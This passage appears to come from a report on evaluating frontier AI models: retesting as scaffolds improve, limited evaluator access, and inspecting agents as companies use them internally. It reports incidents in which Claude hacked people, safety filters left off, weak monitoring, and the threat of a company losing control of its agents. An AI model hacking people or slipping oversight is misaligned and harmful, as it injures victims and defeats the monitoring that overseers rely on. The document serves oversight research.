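Developers or outside evaluators can instead repeat the tests whenever scaffolds improve. This replaces a guess about future gains with a measurement, but it takes skilled people and suitable tasks. Even five models, six scaffolds and four kinds of danger make 120 combinations to test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some models are measured late or not at all because capacity is limited.

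Evaluators may not have enough time to test even a single model thoroughly. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

The available tests also have too few hard tasks to find the limits of strong models. METR (2026) tested the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.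 A scaffold that rechecked the instructions at each step might reduce the misreadings, and a retest should look for this kind of change.

Harder tasks take longer to build and run. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR created with Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could already complete versions of this task that would take people weeks.

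Even with more money for retesting, testers wouldn't know when a new test is due, because people who build scaffolds for crime don't announce them. A retest may also come too late if people have already downloaded the model's weights, because the company can't withdraw them. It can still restrict a model that runs on its own computers.

### Inspecting the system in use

Evaluators can also examine a company's agents as its staff use them, with the same tools, permissions and monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach, which assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month.

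An inspection of this kind can cover models that never reach the public. Anthropic disclosed in its August report an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release, so a test timed to a public launch would never take place. An inspection can also reveal safeguards that exist but aren't running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. A test of the standard product, with the filters on, would not have found this.

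Assessing the whole system also makes it harder to explain an incident away. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked people were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A wrong setting and a badly behaved model need different fixes, but the victims were hacked either way, so a useful assessment has to cover both.

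Such reviews require companies to give outsiders access to their systems and confidential information, and the companies usually want a say in what the outsiders publish. Anthropic could redact private information from METR's November review, though METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. In the October review, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

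An inspection covers only the systems that inspectors can see, and only while they are looking. It could work well for the danger that a company loses control of its own agents, because the company knows which scaffolds it runs. It is much weaker against misuse by outsiders, who build their own scaffolds. If a model's weights can be downloaded, nobody can inspect every copy, and anyone who retests it can only warn people about a danger already in circulation, so the margin has to be in place before the release.
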